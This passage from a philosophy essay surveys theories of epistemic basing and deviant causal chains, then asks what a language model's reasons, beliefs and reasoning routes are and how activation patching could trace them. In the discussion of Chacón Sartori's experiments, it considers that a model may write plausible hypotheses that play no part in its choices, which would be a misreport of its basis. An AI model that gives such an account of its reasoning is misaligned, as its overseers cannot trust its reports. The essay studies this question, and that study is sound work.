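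One of her objections is that Joint Causation blurs the line between a basis for a belief and what enables that basis to support it. If I infer q from p and "if p then q", those two beliefs are my premises, and my acceptance of the rule that connects them is not a third premise. Distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes keeps these roles separate. If the basis and the taking are causes of the same sort, the taking could count as one more basis.

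Her other objection is a case in which someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and so she comes to believe that she is perspiring. Both thoughts helped to cause the belief, as Joint Causation requires, but the heat of the room is not her reason for it. Moser's own version avoids the objection only by stipulating that the causal route is nondeviant.

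With a small change, the case is a problem for Ye's theory as well. Suppose that the thought of the heat excites this woman only because she takes it as a sign that she is perspiring, and she dreads being seen to sweat. The taking now explains why the thought of the heat leads to the belief, as the third step requires. But she still holds the belief because she can feel the sweat. The panicking juror may be in the same position, since the fingerprint report could well horrify her because she sees that it points to Mansour's guilt. The theory needs to add that the taking must make the reason effective *in the right way*, which raises the original problem again, this time about the taking.

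### Responding to the support, or representing it

In *The normative force of reasoning*, Ralph Wedgwood (2006) treats reasoning as a causal process and tries to solve the problem of deviant chains without relying on the thinker's opinion about whether the reason supports the belief. As Jewell (2015) explains in *Believing for Reasons*, in the simplest piece of reasoning a person's existing mental states directly cause a new belief precisely because they make that belief rational. This happens only if the causing manifests a general disposition to form, over a wide range of subjects, whatever beliefs one's present states make rational. The panicking juror fails this test even if she sees what the report shows, because she would have been equally certain on weaker evidence, which a disposition that followed rational support would not allow.

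The theory covers only good reasoning. A juror who convicts because a coin came up heads does base the belief in the defendant's guilt on the toss, but the toss does not make that belief rational, so it cannot have caused the belief by making it rational. Jewell reports that Wedgwood acknowledges this limitation. It is a serious one for anybody who has to judge particular cases, because they are often looking for a bad basis.

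Neta's *Basing is Conjuring* returns to the thinker's own view of the reason and asks what exactly that view must be about. In his first example, So-Hyun hears her friend Adede say "look at that Chinese Crested dog right there". So-Hyun does not trust Adede about dogs, but the remark makes her look. Seeing the dog reminds her what the breed looks like, so she comes to believe that it is a Chinese Crested. Adede's word is good evidence, and hearing it helped cause So-Hyun's belief. But it is not her basis for the belief, because it only directed her attention.

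Neta then tests three proposals on variants of Davidson's climber. On the weakest, the climber's want must help to explain his letting go, and he must think of some link between the two as justifying what he does. That is too easy to satisfy, since he could let go from nerves while thinking of a link that does not exist. The next proposal requires him to think of the link that actually explains his letting go. But the want could unnerve him into letting go and thereby also cause him to regard that same link as a justification, and it would still not be his reason. So Neta settles on a stronger condition, that the link must hold *in virtue of* the person's representing it as justifying. The climber does not meet this condition, since his nerves would have loosened his grip whatever he thought about them. Neta compares the way a registrar makes a couple married by pronouncing them so. In a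 later version, which Blake-Turner summarises, the representation cannot exist unless the person is also manifesting a disposition to let the reason guide her, and the account is neutral on whether a basis has to be a cause.

### A belief about support

Ye thinks the taking has to be a full belief, and she argues from cases where people learn that their thinking may be impaired. A detective correctly concludes from fingerprints and testimony that Jack is the murderer, then learns that his coffee contained a drug that damages reasoning without the drinker noticing. His evidence supports the conclusion as strongly as before, because the coffee has no bearing on whether Jack did it. Yet he ought to be less sure. According to Ye, he can no longer justifiably believe that his evidence supports his conclusion, and a belief is properly based only when the belief about support is itself justified.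 If taking were merely a disposition to believe the conclusion given the evidence, nothing would be wrong with the detective's taking, because that disposition is as reliable as it ever was. The requirement that the belief about support be justified also explains why Miss Improper's belief is improperly based, since she trusted her evidence because of the tea leaves.

Neta agrees that doubt about the connection can undermine a belief without counting against the evidence or the conclusion, which he calls *side defeat*. But he denies that the doubt must be about what supports what. A person might have strong evidence for a psychological law that people who judge accurately what supports a given belief usually have a disorder that makes that belief unresponsive to their reasons. She could still justifiably believe that her evidence supports her conclusion, but she would have grounds to doubt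 that she held the conclusion because of the evidence, and she should be less confident in the conclusion. The example is far-fetched, but it shows a distinction that Ye's theory does not make, between a person's view of how the evidence bears on the question and her view of what is moving her to believe, which is the only one of the two that concerns the route.

### Carroll's regress

In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined a Tortoise who accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise grants this as a third premise but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, that the first three are enough, and so on without end. A theory of basing faces the same regress if it treats taking a reason to support a conclusion as a belief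 that works as another premise. The thinker would have to take her reason and that belief together to support the conclusion, and then take all of that to support it.

Much of the recent argument about this concerns inference, the most familiar way of basing one belief on others. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) returns to a view he had pursued for some years, that inferring is something a thinker does and not merely something that happens in her. The view centres on his Taking Condition, which Hlobil quotes in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It says that a thinker who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. To avoid the regress, Boghossian explains taking as following a rule, and he leaves rule-following unexplained. *What the tortoise should do* objects that this stops the regress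 by leaving what needed explaining mysterious. Wright (2012) accepts that nobody can meet the Taking Condition by appeal to processes below the level of the person, and concludes that philosophers should drop it.

Ye's reply leaves nothing primitive. In her theory, the thinker's taking the reason to support the belief is a structuring cause, not a premise or a basis. Similarly, once engineers have connected a mouse to a cursor, nobody has to press a second button to make the connection work. A regress about justification remains, because a properly based belief needs a justified belief about support, which seems to need a basis of its own. Ye answers that the series ends. A man asked why he thinks he is mortal can cite the mortality of all humans, then the correctness of the rule that takes him from there to his own mortality, but after that he has no more reasons to give. She holds that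 beliefs in rules this basic are justified without being based on anything. She accepts that evidence of a person's faulty reasoning therefore could not undermine these beliefs in the way that the drugged coffee undermines the detective's belief.

This stops the regress but weakens the defence against deviance. *What the tortoise should do* makes this objection to Adam Leite, who also treats the belief about support as a background condition. The background belief must do something. If it simply causes the inference to go through, like a brain implant that produces beliefs, it is no better than the brute causes it was meant to exclude. If it involves the thinker's seeing how that belief bears on what she is inferring, there is a second taking to explain. The altered perspiration case shows that the first is a real possibility.

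### Children, and people who disown their reasons

A young child who hears barking and believes there is a dog outside seems to believe it for a reason, though the child has no concept of evidence. Jewell takes this to show that basing a belief on a reason does not require any belief about whether the reason supports it. Jewell adds that justification seems to pass from one of a child's beliefs to another, as it does in adults.

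Ye tries to make the belief that a reason supports a conclusion less demanding. A thinker can have it by thinking "if this, then that", without the word "support", and it need never come to mind. But she accepts that if a two-year-old's brain registers no general connection between how things look and how they are, then seeing a tree brutely causes the child to believe that there is a tree. Ye sees no difference between this and Joe's coming to believe that he is running. There is a difference, though, unless one has already rejected every test based on the shape of the causal route. The child's belief depends directly on the content of what she sees, whereas Joe's lateness affects his belief only by making him run.

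According to Blake-Turner, Neta replies that creatures able to believe and act for reasons can arguably represent one thing as justifying another, at least in a way that doesn't require concepts. About simpler animals, Neta is tempted to say that there are reasons why a fly moves towards the light, but no reasons for which it does so. This may be right about flies. For dogs and infants, we can find out whether they represent one thing as justifying another only by looking at how their beliefs respond to evidence.

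The requirement also runs into trouble with adults. Jewell describes Sara, whom a philosopher has persuaded that behaviour is no evidence of what anyone feels. Occasionally she slips and believes that someone is in a certain state of mind because of how he is behaving, though she still thinks his behaviour doesn't support that belief. Ye denies that a person can base a belief on something she thinks is irrelevant to it, because then she could also base it on something she thinks counts against it, which looks impossible. Jewell answers that irrational people do hold conflicting beliefs. A defender of the requirement could say that Sara briefly takes the behaviour to be evidence after all. That may well be true, but the only sign of it is that she has formed the belief, so we can't first check whether she takes the behaviour to be evidence and then use the answer to decide whether she based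 the belief on it.

*Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that a thinker can infer without representing her premises as supporting her conclusion. She treats them as support only in the trivial sense that she draws the conclusion from them. Jewell holds a similar view of basing. If they are right, "she takes the evidence to support it" means the same as "she believes it on the basis of the evidence", so we cannot use the first to test whether the second is true.

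### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, think that something less than a belief can serve most of the purposes that Boghossian wanted taking to serve. They propose that the basic rules of inference are built into the architecture of the mind. A rule is built in if, whenever the system has a thought that fits the rule's "if" part, it will produce a thought that fits the "then" part, unless something interferes. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so no regress starts. The rule applies to the structure of the thoughts, whatever they are about. Someone who thinks "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" will move to "the streets are wet" because the thoughts have the form that the rule requires.

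As evidence, they cite a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they did not consciously see it. The subjects then processed q faster. When the masked item was q instead, they did not process p faster, although the sentence had mentioned both. They had apparently drawn the valid inference, but not the fallacious one, without noticing. This is hard to reconcile with a theory on which inferring is always a conscious act.

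The account also gives a practical way to tell inference from association, the habit-like link between two ideas that have often occurred together. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring from something's being a banana that it is yellow. But an association between the two ideas will remain, and will fade only after she has encountered one without the other many times.

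Most evidence, however, does not support its conclusion by form alone. Nothing in the form of "the fingerprints match" leads to "Mansour is guilty". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that even the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured and uses it. Otherwise it is an association. The belief about support therefore returns as an ordinary premise, and only the last step from premises to conclusion runs on a built-in rule. This gives taking a smaller role than Ye does, and it avoids the Tortoise's regress. But it requires a lot of the juror, who must have some thought connecting prints with guilt each time she reasons from one to the other.

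This account treats deviance as interference. Its example is someone who usually reasons well, but a blow to the head at the right moment makes them go from two ordinary premises to the conclusion that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow acts on the neurons, a level below the thoughts, so the transition is a *performance error* and doesn't follow a rule of the person's mind. The account covers glitches in more detail than Ye does, but it works only if we can say which neural events are part of the system's normal operation and which interrupt it.

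### Breakdowns in the brain

Jewell bases his argument on lasting damage, rather than a momentary event like a blow to the head, and uses it against several causal theories in turn.

Ann has a malfunction that makes her believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. She agonises over the compulsion but can't shake it. When she comes to believe that her boss Prabha is rude, this belief directly causes and sustains a belief that Prabha is her friend. The malfunction is a settled disposition, so requiring a settled disposition does not exclude the case. Requiring Ann also to believe that rude people are likely to be her friends does not exclude it either, if that belief plays no part. The belief about support does play a part in the case of John, who has a lesion. Whenever he believes that someone is rude, and that this makes the person likely to be his friend,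 the lesion causes the two beliefs together to produce the belief that the person is his friend. In this way he comes to believe that Anna is his friend. Jewell judges that John does not believe this for the reason that Anna is rude, because John's reasoning played no part. Jewell notes that a belief about support might act alongside the other belief or enable it to have its effect, and he intends his objection to cover both possibilities. If it does, Ye's theory fails along with the others.

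A third case is meant as a counterexample to Wedgwood's theory. A disease has taken away Carlos's ability to infer q from p and "if p then q", and a lucky lesion then restores the pattern by a malfunction. He believes that today is Memorial Day, and that if it is Memorial Day it is a holiday, and the lesion makes these beliefs cause the belief that it is a holiday. Wedgwood had considered a similar case and replied that an implanted compulsion would be unconnected with any general ability to reason. Jewell objects that Wedgwood's theory is stated in terms of general dispositions, and Carlos has such a disposition, since over a wide range of subjects he forms the beliefs that his other beliefs make rational, even if one part of that disposition has an odd cause.

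Jewell concludes that no causal theory can exclude neurological breakdown as long as it appeals only to things like direct causes, dispositions and further beliefs. This doesn't refute causal theories in general, and his own account is causal. The cases also depend on the stipulation that John's belief comes from the lesion *and not from reasoning*. Without those last words, one could equally say, as McCain would, that the lesion has changed how John's brain carries out an inference from two premises that do support the conclusion. Jewell concedes that some damage affects a person's ability to believe for reasons without bypassing it. To tell whether John's lesion affected that ability or bypassed it, we would already need to know how the two differ.

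He looks for the answer in what the ability is for. A *capacity*, in his sense, has an aim, but a mere disposition need not. His skin is disposed to react to wool, but it does not succeed at anything by doing so. The capacity to believe for reasons is a capacity to sustain one belief by another. Its function is to make beliefs sensitive to good reasons, so that a person gives up a belief when the reasons for it are no longer good enough. People believe things for poor reasons when they exercise this capacity badly, much as sweating can fail to cool the body. A route is deviant when it is not an exercise of this capacity. The causal link in John's head does not have this function. Ann's would not have it either, even if she learned to switch her compulsion on at will to stay cheerful, because the function of that capacity would be to improve her mood.

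This gives the verdicts Jewell wants, and it fits Keil's point that a chain is deviant only relative to some standard. Like Turri's extension of his account to machines, it settles a case only when we know what the system is for.

### The tests side by side

The table applies the tests to five cases, and the reason should count as a basis for the belief only in the last two. In the first case, horror always convinces the juror of a defendant's guilt, and the report horrifies her because she sees what it shows. I leave out the scalded leg case, which every test excludes.

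| Test | Panicking juror | Joe, late and running | John's lesion | Mud and the gardener | Coin-toss juror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verdict to match* | *not a basis* | *not a basis* | *not a basis* | *basis* | *basis* |
| Route stays inside the mind | basis | not a basis | basis | basis | basis |
| Direct cause (McCain) | not a basis | not a basis | basis | not a basis | basis |
| Belief varies with the reason's content | not a basis | unclear | basis | basis | basis |
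| Manifests a habit of thought (Turri) | basis | basis, unless the habit must be one of treating lateness as a sign | basis | basis | basis |
| Reason and taking jointly cause the belief | basis | not a basis | basis | basis | basis |
| Taking causes the reason to cause the belief (Ye) | basis | not a basis | basis, if the lesion works through the taking | basis | basis |
| Reason causes the belief by making it rational (Wedgwood) | not a basis | not a basis | disputed, as with Carlos | basis | not a basis |
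| Link holds because the thinker represents it as justifying (Neta) | not a basis | not a basis | disputed | basis | basis |
| Built-in rule (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | not a basis | not a basis | depends on whether the lesion counts as interference | basis, given a connecting belief | basis, given a connecting belief |
| Capacity with the function of following reasons (Jewell) | not a basis | not a basis | not a basis | basis | basis |

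## What stands for the reason, the belief and the route in a language model

Every test in the table starts from a reason, a belief and a route between them, and in the human cases it is clear what each of these is. The panicking juror's reason is what she learned from the fingerprint report, her belief is that Mansour is guilty, and the route runs through her panic. When a language model receives a summary of the trial and answers "guilty", there could be several candidates for each of the three, and the same computation can pass or fail a test depending on which candidates we choose.

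### The reason

The simplest candidate for the reason is the sentence about the fingerprints that appears in the *prompt*, the text that someone gives the model. Anyone can read it, and an experimenter can delete or reword it without touching the network. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied the evidence supplied with each question to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and measured the models' accuracy and confidence. For arithmetic problems, one kind of evidence was a worked solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer. GPT-3.5 solved 8 per cent of the problems without help, 95 per cent with a sound solution and 84 per cent with the faulty one. It may have just copied the final answer. So even when a text affects an answer, we may not know which part of the text the answer is based on.

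A more basic objection to this choice is that Miss Knowit cannot base her verdict on a page of the report that she never took in, so McCain counts only mental states as reasons. The closest parallel in a model is an internal state that represents the fingerprints as matching, but someone has to find that state. Researchers can often read a given content off a network's internal states, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that this shows only that the information is present. They contrast it with an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states damaged its ability to match verbs to their subjects. A representation that the network never uses is like the evidence in Miss Not's head.

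The reason could also be a line of the model's written reasoning, such as "the prints place Mansour's hand on the weapon". This most resembles what a person would cite if asked for a reason, and it can state how the evidence bears on the verdict. But the model wrote the line, so we can also ask what the line is based on, and the verdict may not depend on it.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that nothing in a prompt can be a model's own reason. They hold that believing something for a reason requires believing the reason, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are lasting states stored in its *weights*, the adjustable numbers set by training. Because a conversation does not change the weights, a model told that Baltimore is not in Texas cannot come to believe it. The statement is a good reason to stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas, but it cannot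 be the model's reason.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that only a lasting state can be a reason, though the paper counts passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. A juror who draws a conclusion as soon as she hears a witness has based it on the testimony, even if she has forgotten the testimony by evening. An internal state that represents the fingerprint evidence during one pass could serve as such a judgement. The argument better supports choosing internal states over prompt text as a model's reasons than denying that models have reasons.

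### The belief

What people see and rely on is the answer, and its probability can serve as a measure of how strongly the model "believes" it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to ask the model whether something is the case and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and likewise of all the ways of saying no. The strength of the belief is then

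yes ÷ (yes + no).

If the various forms of "yes" together get a probability of 0.6 and the forms of "no" get 0.2, the strength of the belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The remaining 0.2, which went to evasive replies, is left out. This measure is called "revealed belief", and it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. Kim and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, read off the token probabilities, and sampled many answers to see how often they agreed. When the evidence reached the right answer by guesswork or bad reasoning, confidence rose slightly as measured by token probabilities and by agreement between samples, but stated confidence showed no significant difference. Whether that evidence affected the "belief" at all therefore depends on the measure used.

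An answer is also more like an action than a belief. A model told to play the prosecutor will answer "guilty" whatever its internal states represent about Mansour. *Position* (2025) raises a similar doubt about *base models*, which developers train only to continue text, because it is unclear whether their output is an attempt at a correct answer. These cases are a reason to identify the belief with an internal state that represents Mansour as guilty, and to treat the answer as its usual expression. The route then has two parts, from evidence to belief and from belief to answer, and either could be deviant.

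But a state can represent Mansour as guilty without being a belief that he is, as when someone imagines it. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. On their view, the internal states of a base model are not beliefs, because their function is to help predict text, and a false state could do that perfectly. Further training can change this. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and adjust the weights towards higher ratings, and if the ratings reward truthfulness, being true becomes part of the states' function. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the ratings may only track what the raters believe to be true. If they are right about base models, those models have no beliefs that could be based on evidence, and the question of deviance first arises for models with this further training.

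### The route

If the model gives its verdict immediately, the whole route lies within one forward pass, and researchers can measure and alter any step of it.

If the model writes out its reasoning first, part of the route can also run outside the network, as words that return as input. This need not make the route deviant. The written steps can preserve the content of the evidence, as pencil marks do when someone adds up expenses on paper.

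Some philosophers would go further and look for basing only in the written steps. McHugh and Way's *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) describes inference as something that happens at the level of the person, rather than as information processing in the person's parts. In an example from Gottlieb and colleagues, the visual system makes inferences about distant objects from limited data, but nobody thinks the person makes them. One pass through a network looks rather like the visual system's processing, while a written argument, which the model can later cite or correct, looks more like something the model as a whole does.

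A language model produces each written word with a pass through its network, so the route through the text consists of many shorter routes through the network. Within one answer, evidence can affect the verdict both through the written steps and by routes that bypass them. Someone who examines only one of these routes may find that the evidence had no effect there and wrongly conclude that it had no effect at all.

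### How many steps make a route indirect

McCain's definition of a direct cause is relative to a chosen set of variables, and for a network the choice decides the result.

Suppose the only variables are the fingerprint sentence and the answer. If changing the sentence changes the answer, the sentence is a direct cause. It stops being one if we add the internal states at every position after each of the network's forty layers. Each layer works only on the previous layer's output, so once we fix the states after the fortieth layer, nothing earlier affects the answer. By this standard, no answer is ever based on evidence in a prompt.

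We could also divide the network by its operations. In the usual design, each operation adds its result to a running total, and the final step reads the total at the last position. Suppose an attention operation in layer 5 brings the information about the fingerprints to that position. If the variables are the amounts that the operations add, we can change this one amount, hold the others fixed, and see the answer change. The layer 5 operation is then a direct cause of the answer, even though thirty-five layers come after it.

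Brains present the same problem, since neurons fire between any two thoughts. It causes little trouble there because we take our variables from the ordinary vocabulary of beliefs, experiences and feelings, and don't add neurons to the list. Moore (2023) defends this practice in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, arguing that neural events between a reason and a belief don't stop the belief from being based on the reason, as long as the reason triggers them in virtue of being a good reason.

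The natural counterpart for a network is to list only the states that represent something relevant to the question, and to treat the layers in between as the way the network gets from one to the next. This is the most sensible choice, but it has a drawback. We have no ordinary vocabulary for what a network's states represent, so researchers have to find out by experiment, and a new method may add an item to the list. If they discover that a middle layer represents Mansour as having held the weapon, the fingerprint evidence no longer counts as a direct cause of the verdict, even though the network hasn't changed. In the same way, the mud stopped counting as a direct cause of the detective's suspicion. The theory of built-in rules requires that no other factor intervene between two thoughts, and this condition is equally hard to apply until someone has said what would count as another factor.

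### Training as a structuring cause

Ye's theory depends on why the reason has its effect, not on how directly it does. In a model, the fingerprint sentence is the triggering cause, since it sets off the computation that ends in "guilty". Training is a structuring cause in Dretske's sense, because it set the weights so that such a sentence would have that effect.

Training doesn't meet Ye's requirement that the thinker's *taking* the evidence to support the verdict does the structuring, because training is a past process and not an attitude of the model. A juror's upbringing also arranged her mind so that she would find fingerprints convincing, but nobody would equate her upbringing with her taking them to be evidence. The better candidate for the model's taking is the present arrangement of weights, produced by training, that connects fingerprints with guilt.

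Whether that arrangement counts as a taking plausibly depends on how it formed. If it formed only because "fingerprints" and "guilty" often occur together in the training text, a sentence reporting that the prints did *not* match might push the answer the same way. If it formed because training rewarded correct conclusions from evidence, the case for calling it a taking is stronger. Hofweber and colleagues' argument about truth could then be extended to give the connection a function, which Jewell requires of a capacity to believe for reasons. But training for truthfulness gives a function to the states it has shaped, and a model may keep other connections from earlier training that the ratings never affected. So how developers trained a model does not settle the status of any particular route in it.

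### Can arithmetic be a basis?

All of this assumes that a network can contain reasons. Moore's main argument, which concerns people, seems to threaten that assumption. Moore holds that a belief can be based on other mental states but never on a brain process as such. A reason bears logically on a conclusion, but sodium ions entering a cell do not. People can also call their reasons to mind and revise them by deliberating, which they cannot do with the firing of their neurons. Moore adds that beliefs caused by drugs, tumours and lesions lack a proper basis because something other than a justifying reason caused them, and says the same of a belief that ordinary neural activity causes without the person's reasons contributing.

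Moore explicitly allows that the reasons on which a belief is based may be *realised* in brain states, but he denies that the physical properties of those states are the basis. The same can be said of networks, so the argument about ions need not imply that a model's answer is based on nothing because the network runs on multiplication and addition. Someone who thinks that the verdict is based on the fingerprint evidence means that it is based on what certain internal states represent, not on the numbers as numbers. Anyone who insisted that a network contains nothing except arithmetic or the prediction of words would commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does.

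Moore's points about access and revision apply better to language models. A model can give an account of its reasons on request, but that account is further output and need not match the states that produced the answer. Moore requires only that a reason be accessible in principle, and lines of written reasoning meet this requirement more clearly than states in a middle layer. But the requirement is disputed, and anyone who thinks that infants and dogs believe things for reasons will be reluctant to give it much weight.

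### Whether models infer at all

Gottlieb and colleagues also argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate one idea with another. They propose that a transition between two thoughts is probably associative if the only ways to change it directly are *extinction*, which means presenting one thing repeatedly without the other, and *counterconditioning*, which means attaching an opposite value to it. They then apply this test to the ways of changing a model. Suppose a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" learns to follow "sleep" with "furiously". More training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, would weaken the link by extinction. Giving low ratings to replies such as "that's a stupid question" is counterconditioning. Adjusting the randomness of a model's output doesn't act on any particular transition. The remaining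 way is to talk to the model, which they exclude because a prompt cannot give it a reason of its own.

So the argument depends on their view of prompts, which has a further problem. If a model's verdict changes as soon as the prompt adds that the fingerprint report was forged, the verdict seems to have rested on an inference, since an association would linger, as the one between bananas and yellow did. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that a model's learning from examples in a prompt doesn't much resemble associative learning. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, for instance, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They reply that the weights have not changed, so the conversation has not really modified the model. But a juror who learns that one report was forged doesn't change her general habits either, and will still trust fingerprints at the next trial.

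Gottlieb and colleagues also describe Cameron Buckner's theory that inference is a refined form of association, a judgement that the present case resembles earlier ones. His example is a lioness who has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. On that theory, a model that works by association could still be inferring. But if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, no model bases its conclusions on evidence by inference, and sorting routes into deviant and normal ones would be pointless.

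Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reaches a sceptical conclusion from the mathematics. A language model is a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns to each possible context a probability distribution over the next token and depends on nothing outside that context. Reasoning, on the usual definitions, is thinking in a logical and systematic way. Training makes the model's probabilities match those of its data and does nothing to enforce logic, so any logic in the output is only a statistical regularity. Højer suggests two measures of how far the regularity extends:

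- ε is the most that the model's probabilities change when someone rewords the context in a way that preserves its logic;
- δ is the most by which the probability of a valid conclusion, given its premises, falls short of 1.

A perfectly logical model would score zero on both.

These measures are useful and make precise the test of whether a belief varies with the content of its reason, but they share that test's limit. The juror would score perfectly even if the surgeon had read the evidence and installed the fitting belief. A kernel specifies which outputs go with which inputs but not how the system gets from one to the other, so a network that represents the evidence and a lookup table could have the same kernel. Højer's description is therefore correct but cannot show whether an answer has a basis. He also cites experiments from 2024 in which models failed simple reasoning tasks. Millière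 and Buckner report that leading models have since matched or exceeded people on advanced mathematics benchmarks, although they add that high scores can come from shallow regularities.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, similarly deny that models infer explanations from evidence. They argue that models appear to do so because the human texts they learn from already contain the structure of reasoning. Models may get that structure from the texts, but jurors also learn to reason largely from other people, and the origin of a way of thinking does not show that the reasoning is fake.

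### Chacón Sartori's two experiments

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, sets aside the question of what models are and judges their outputs by the standards of epistemology. He concludes that the outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation. His is the only one of the sceptical positions that rests on an experiment about basing.

He ran a loop in which a model received measurements of a system, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting the system's performance, chose a change to make, and received new measurements. The model was mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In one domain, the task was to make ten small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. The model received only rough indicators of what the processor was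 doing, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. In the other domain, the task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 adjustments, and the model received direct measurements of the network's errors.

Chacón Sartori scored how often the change helped, and how often the measurements moved as the hypothesis predicted:

| | Change helped | Hypothesis matched | Gap |
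|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Network training | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The gap differs by 61 points between the domains, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91. For one program, the model proposed processing several numbers at once to reduce failed memory look-ups. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of failed look-ups hardly changed. For the image network, the model correctly identified an unstable training method, but its remedy raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17. He infers that the actions do not come from the explanations in either domain, since the model succeeds despite bad explanations in one and fails despite good ones in the other.

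This does not follow. A ship's doctor who gave sailors lemons because he thought that acid prevents rotting would cure their scurvy, but his reason would still be a false theory. A mechanic who correctly sees that an engine is overheating, and therefore replaces the wrong part, has based the repair on the diagnosis. We would expect both patterns of scores if the model had based every choice on its hypothesis. Chacón Sartori asks for correct actions that come from correct explanations, and so makes success part of basing, but the juror who trusts a coin shows that a belief can have a bad basis.

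The mismatch does not show that the model misreports the basis of its choice. The hypothesis is about the program, not the choice, so it can be false even if it led to the choice, and true even if it played no part. The model may well be misreporting, though. Chacón Sartori suggests that in the compiler domain the choices come from rules of thumb absorbed in training, and that the hypotheses are plausible but play no part. The model would then be like Wiley, who did see a roadrunner but gives a false account of how he knows.

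He also varied how many earlier rounds of results the model was given. The average success rate was 33 per cent with five rounds and 20 per cent with ten, and he argues that choices based on accumulated evidence should have improved. But success fell from 50 per cent to zero on one program and rose from zero to 40 per cent on another, which suggests that the extra results did affect the choices, though not reliably for the better. Extra results don't reliably help people who base decisions on noisy evidence either.

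The model wrote the hypothesis before choosing, so the hypothesis was part of its input and could have affected the choice. A test of basing would have to change the hypothesis. An experimenter could keep the measurements the same, replace the hypothesis about memory with one about some other fault, and let the model choose again. If the choice stayed the same for a wide range of substitutes, the hypothesis probably had no effect on it. If the choice changed to suit each substitute, the hypothesis did have an effect, and the next question would be whether it did so in the right way.

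## Tracing a route by changing a model's internal states

Replacing a model's hypothesis with a different one would test whether that text affects the model's choice, but would not reveal the steps in between. To trace those steps, researchers change the model's internal states. They can record every state during a run, overwrite any of them, and repeat the run with nothing else altered. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that this makes it easy to learn what would have happened if a state had been different, whereas such counterfactuals are hard to learn in medicine.

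### Two inputs that differ only in the evidence

The basic method is *patching*, which replaces an internal state in one run of a network with the state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a model reads a summary of Mansour's trial and answers "guilty". The experimenter writes a second summary that changes only the evidence of interest, for example by attributing the fingerprints on the weapon to someone else, and the model answers "innocent".

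Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of comparison decides what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Using "The Louvre is in" as the comparison locates the states that carry the landmark, while using an Italian version of the same sentence locates the states that carry the language. To look for a route through alarm at Mansour's trial, one would therefore want a different comparison input that reports the same fingerprint match in calmer words. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the comparison input largely defines the task.

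The experimenter also needs a measure of the answer. The network gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two scores, here "guilty" minus "innocent", to the probability of "guilty". Adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The score difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), changing the measure or how the comparison is constructed can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

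### Restoring a state and removing it

The experimenter runs the model on one of the two inputs and saves its internal states. She then runs it on the other input, replaces one state with its saved counterpart, and records how much the score difference changes. She repeats this for each state she wants to test, usually starting with large pieces, such as everything at one position after one layer, and then moving to smaller ones.

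Patching can restore a state or remove it. We restore a state by copying it from the original run into the comparison run, which tests whether it is enough to bring back the verdict of "guilty". We remove a state by replacing it in the original run with the corresponding state from the comparison run, which tests whether it is necessary for the verdict. Researchers call these two operations denoising and noising.

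Removing a state and restoring one can give different results. Suppose that a model answers "guilty" only if its fingerprint state and its motive state both point to Mansour. Removing either state changes the verdict, but if both have been removed, restoring only one doesn't bring the verdict back. If either state were enough, restoring one would bring it back, and removing only one would have no effect.

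A successful restoration can also be misleading. A state late in the network already contains the results of earlier layers, so restoring it brings back whatever they contributed. Restoring the entire final state at the last position always brings back the verdict, so this test can't show how the evidence reached that state.

### Following a path

A patched state normally affects everything that comes after it. *Path patching* limits the change to one connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to study *attention heads*, the smaller operations that work side by side within each layer's attention operation. To test the connection from one head, the sender, to a later one, the receiver, the experimenter:

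1. runs the model on both inputs and saves the states;
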